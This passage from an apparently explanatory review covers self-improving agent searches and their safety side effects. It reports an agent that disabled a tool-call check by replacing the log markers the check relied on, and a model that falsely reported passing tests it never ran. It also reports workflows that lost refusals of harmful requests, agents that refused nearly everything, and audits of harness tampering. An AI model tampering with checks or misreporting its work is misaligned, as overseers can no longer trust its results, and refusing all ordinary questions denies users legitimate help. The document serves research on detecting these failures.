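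A search could keep or reject a workflow that writes down a useful lesson after each problem, depending on whether the evaluation carries lessons forward. Suppose writing a lesson lowers accuracy by 0.5 points and having earlier lessons raises it by 3. If every run starts from nothing, the workflow loses 0.5 points. If the evaluation links ten problems and carries the lessons forward, the workflow loses 0.5 points on the first problem and gains 2.5 on each of the other nine, for an average gain of 2.2 points.

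How far ahead a benefit can lie depends on what a search evaluates together:

| What the search evaluates together | What it can favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One short question | A better answer to that question | Votes in AFlow |
| One long task | Early steps that help later ones | The written record in EvoMAS |
| A line of self-edited agents | Changes that help later versions | The archive rule of the DGM |

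A property that does not raise the score can still be present. The model may already have it from training, or it may come with a change that raises the score for another reason. But the search cannot select it for its long-term benefit.

The DGM is different because its archive rejects agents that can no longer edit code, whatever their score. This directly preserves the ability to keep self-modifying. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run, just over half of the new agents passed this check. If each edit had that chance independently and an agent could never regain the ability, only about one lineage in 800 could still edit code after ten edits. Discarding broken agents at every step makes long lineages possible.

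But it preserves only a fairly narrow ability. An agent passes by editing code, and it gets no credit for trying to stay in the archive or for having many descendants. The formula for choosing parents even lowers an agent's weight with each working child it has. Changes that make working children more likely can still spread, because those children inherit the code and can become parents themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rewards such changes more directly by rating an agent on how well its whole line of descendants performs.

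## When the score rises and the purpose is missed

A search can return a high-scoring system that nobody should use. One reason is selection optimism, which a test on new tasks corrects. Other failures persist however often the test is repeated, and the remedy depends on where the fault lies:

- The score can be at fault. It rewards a system that doesn't do the job, so the check has to change.
- The selected system can be at fault. The score is about right, but the system does part of the job badly or breaks a rule. The agent that won on ARC, for example, scrambled its own reviewers' feedback. Someone has to repair the code or continue the search.
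- The system can do the job and earn its score while the search changes something that the score never measured. Finding such a side effect takes a separate test.

### A check for invented tool calls

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log, it reported that six tests on Django code had all passed, but it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM, their search over self-editing coding agents, to look for a fix.

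They changed only the number of tasks and the scoring. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, because they assumed that a model that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. For each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no invented calls, and a second point if every call to Claude also used a tool. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

The check relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log next to the name, input and result of every real tool call. A model that imitates a tool call tends to copy the markers too, so the check searched for them in the model's own text. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking code from it.

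The search ran for 150 iterations, and agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the model's text. Deleting them doesn't make the model run the tests, but it should keep the model from relying on a result it made up. If each point was all or nothing, 1.67 means five points out of six. In that case, the check found no invented calls on any task, and the missing point was for a call to Claude that used no tool.

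Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. The second replaced the markers with a record that had separate fields for the tool's name, input and result. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". The log still recorded the real calls, but the checking program no longer had any markers to find in the model's text. The agent had disabled the check without solving the problem, which Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking.

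The main fault was in the score, because the check depended on code that the agent could edit. But the agent also broke an explicit instruction, and a better check wouldn't make it more likely to follow instructions in future.

This case shows that such a search can find a shortcut within two edits, even when the agent can't see the checking code. It doesn't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues say that objective hacking was more frequent when they left the checking code visible, but they give no counts.

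The case also doesn't show that the model meant to cheat. Tidying a log format is ordinary programming work, and selection rewards the edit whatever the reason for it. If each edit had a 1% chance of disabling the markers by accident, there would be a 78% chance of at least one such accident in 150 edits. A search that returns the highest-scoring agent would then return the one with the disabled markers, since the best real repair scored only 1.67. The instruction to leave the markers alone makes an accident less plausible, though models do sometimes overlook instructions.

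### Workflows that refuse less often

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful results "misevolution". They looked for it in systems that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. For workflows, they ran AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B for 20 rounds on HumanEval's programming tasks. The search started from a single model call that writes the answer. The best workflow it found makes three independent attempts and uses another call to select from them.

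They then gave both versions the requests for harmful code in a benchmark called RedCode-Gen, which had played no part in the search. They also tested the workflow with an added instruction telling the selecting call to pay attention to safety:

| System | Requests refused (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| AFlow's workflow | 5.6 | 83.1 |
| AFlow's workflow with a safety instruction | 13.1 | 77.5 |

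These percentages all fit a set of 160 requests, which would mean that refusals fell from 58 to 9. That drop is far too large to be explained by the choice of requests. But it comes from one search with one model, and another search might have returned a workflow that behaves differently. A workflow selected on HumanEval should also write working code more often, whether or not the code is harmful, so better programming may explain some of the rise in fulfilled requests, but it can't explain the drop in refusals.

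Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to the call that selects between solutions, which tends to choose the more detailed one. In their example, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's control server over one that only simulated this by printing text. This tendency probably helps on HumanEval, but on a harmful request it leads the call to choose the answer that complies most fully.

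This effect could cut the refusal rate from 36.3% to 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%, if the three attempts each refused independently 36.3% of the time and the selecting call always picked an attempt that wasn't a refusal when there was one. The workflow would then refuse only when all three attempts did (0.363³ ≈ 0.048).

However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the model ran at temperature 0.1 and repeated attempts with the same prompt should mostly agree. If they always agreed, the workflow would still refuse 36.3% of requests. AFlow can also rewrite prompts, so a changed prompt may be part of the cause. The safety instruction recovered only 7.5 of the 30.7 points lost, so either the instruction was weak or the selecting call wasn't the only cause. A single attempt using the final workflow's prompt would help separate the two explanations.

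HumanEval measured programming, as intended, and the loss of refusals is a side effect. The benchmark contains no requests for harmful code, so a workflow that refused all such requests could score the same as one that refused none.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar drop in refusals without changing a workflow or selecting among several attempts. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, compared with 99.4% without them. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

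### Searches that ignored safety

Searching for capability alone doesn't always make a system less safe. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, ran an evolutionary search that scored only correct answers, with GPT-4o mini inside the agents. They then tested the winners on SaladData, a set of harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. They also tested agents that Hu and colleagues had found with Meta Agent Search. These are the percentages of safe responses, with margins of about four points:

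| Benchmark used in the search | Most accurate starting agent | AgentBreeder's winner | Meta Agent Search's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 31.2 | 39.4 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 17.8 | 58.0 | 76.4 |
| GPQA | 55.6 | 43.8 | 61.0 |

The impact on safety is better described as large but inconsistent, although Rosser and Foerster call it insignificant. Their winning agents were 8 and 40 points safer on two benchmarks and 12 points less safe on the third. The starting agents also differed widely in safety, although nobody had selected them for it. The arrangement of calls evidently affects how a model responds to harmful requests, and accuracy on science or reading questions doesn't predict whether the responses become safer or less safe.

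### Adding safety to the objective

If the score leaves out safety, an obvious remedy is to include it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the paper on SICA, suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new agent must pass. Rosser and Foerster tried a version of this in AgentBreeder.

The search started with the same seven hand-designed agents as Meta Agent Search. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new agents by changing an existing agent or combining two. A separate model judged the agents' responses to 100 harmful requests, using yes/no questions based on the principles for Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's constitution.

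Rosser and Foerster kept capability and safety as separate scores during the search. They grouped agents with similar names and code, and chose parents from the Pareto front of each group. An agent is on the front if no other agent in the group is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose one agent gets 70% of answers right and responds safely 40% of the time, and another scores 60% and 80%. Both are on the front, but a third agent with 55% and 75% is not, because the second scores higher on both measures.

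They ran a separate search for each of three capability benchmarks, and also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The table compares the safest starting agent, which first asks for the principles behind a question, with agents from the searches:

| Benchmark and agent | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, safest starting agent | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
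| DROP, selected agent | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU, safest starting agent | 79.2 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| MMLU, selected agent | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA, safest starting agent | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| GPQA, selected agent | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA, safest agent found | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

The selected agents gave safe responses 32 percentage points more often on average (the paper's 79.4% is the relative increase). According to the abstract, capability also stayed the same or improved. This holds for MMLU and GPQA, but the selected agent for DROP scored 9 points lower than the safest starting agent and 16 points lower than the most capable one. The DROP search also found an agent that kept its capability, scoring 79.0, but that agent gave safe responses only 46.4% of the time. A user would have to choose between a small gain in safety and a large one that lowers accuracy.

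The safest agent on GPQA shows a fault in the new score. It gave safe responses 95.2% of the time but was far less helpful than any starting agent. Rosser and Foerster found that some agents replied "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain. The safety judge rated these refusals safe because they harm no one. Rosser and Foerster used the helpfulness test to detect such agents and excluded them from their final selection.

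The idea may have come from the meta agent's instructions, in which Rosser and Foerster listed changes to try. One was a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harmful patterns. An agent that applies this fail-safe too broadly refuses everything unfamiliar.

The safety measurements may also be less precise than they look. Rosser and Foerster scored the seven starting agents again in another experiment, with the scale reversed so that unsafe responses earned points. For six agents, the safety rates in the two experiments were within eight points of each other. The seventh, which first picks an expert role, gave safe responses 18.0% of the time in one experiment and 53.6% in the other. Either one of those figures is an error or the results can vary by much more than the reported margins of error, which puts the eight-point safety gain on GPQA in doubt.

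The experiment with the reversed scale searched for agents that were both capable and unsafe. Its most harmful agent gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for plain chain of thought. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe agents are easier to find, partly because this search ran for only ten generations. But each rate has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so their ranges overlap, and the searches for safe agents produced much larger changes. GPT-4o mini was already so easy to mislead with these requests that there was little room to make it worse.

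### Does readable code make a workflow easier to audit?

Hu and colleagues argue that searching over code has a safety advantage because people can often read the resulting program, which makes it easier to debug. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* also names human oversight as a key safeguard, but calls it clearly inadequate on its own for systems that also update their weights.

The edit that removed the markers partly supports this argument. It fits on a page, its comment mentions the markers, and the DGM's archive records which agent it came from. Retraining a model's weights leaves nothing comparable to read. But a reviewer who read the agent's code without knowing how the score was calculated would probably take the edit for an ordinary clean-up.

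Much simpler safeguards could have caught this edit. A program could have compared the marker lines before and after each change, or the researchers could have put the logging in code that the agent couldn't edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes the second approach. It lets an agent rewrite its own harness, the code around the model, and warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions or get answers without doing the task. The safeguards are therefore outside the editable code, and include isolated test environments and a scan of the agent's runs for reward hacking. The paper still recommends reviewing the final code before use.

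The AFlow workflow that rarely refused is a harder case for Hu and colleagues' argument. It just makes three attempts and chooses one, and Shao and colleagues say it looked innocuous. The problem is how the model behaves when it runs the workflow, so a reviewer would have to test the workflow on harmful requests.

Reviewing every edit by hand also takes time, and Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested whether language models could do it. They took recorded code changes from AFlow, the DGM and Hyperagents, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits. One edit in each pair broke a rule, for example by overwriting a measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. The other served the same apparent purpose in the same place without breaking the rule. Models then had to find the bad edits:

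| Auditing model | Bad edits found (%) | Harmless edits flagged (%) | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7 | 9.3 | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2 | 9.4 | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 6.3 | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8 | 0.2 | $15 |

The test had 1,801 samples, so Luna cost less than half a cent per sample. At that price, auditing all 150 edits in the marker experiment would cost under a dollar. Readable code makes a cheap first check possible, but this check misses a quarter of the bad edits, so it can't replace other safeguards. The models were worse at explaining what was wrong with an edit than at spotting a bad one. Even Sol named the right kind of violation for only 61.3% of the bad edits.

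Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published runs of four search methods. Luna flagged at least one case of tampering in 84.6% of iterations for Meta Agent Search, 73.6% for Hyperagents, 63.1% for the DGM and 18.3% for AFlow.

Wang and colleagues count any broken obligation as tampering, whether or not it was deliberate or helped the agent's score, so these figures don't mean that most edits are cheating. Meta Agent Search has the highest rate, although its meta agent writes only one function, which doesn't include the scoring code. Many of these findings may be ordinary faults in the selected systems.

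False alarms may also inflate the rates. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits in the test, and one iteration can change many parts of the code. Ten independent harmless edits would have a 48% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may cause fewer, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble bad ones. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but they had no verified labels for the real code changes to compare the findings with.

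The final best agents had an average of 5.2 of the reported problems in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the DGM, compared with 0.3 in AFlow, whose runs are much shorter. Some problems appeared in the first ten iterations and remained after 80 to 100. Like useless steps, faults that don't lower the score can survive selection, and every later agent in the line can inherit them. Reviewing an edit before it enters the archive is therefore much easier than tracing its effects through dozens of descendants.
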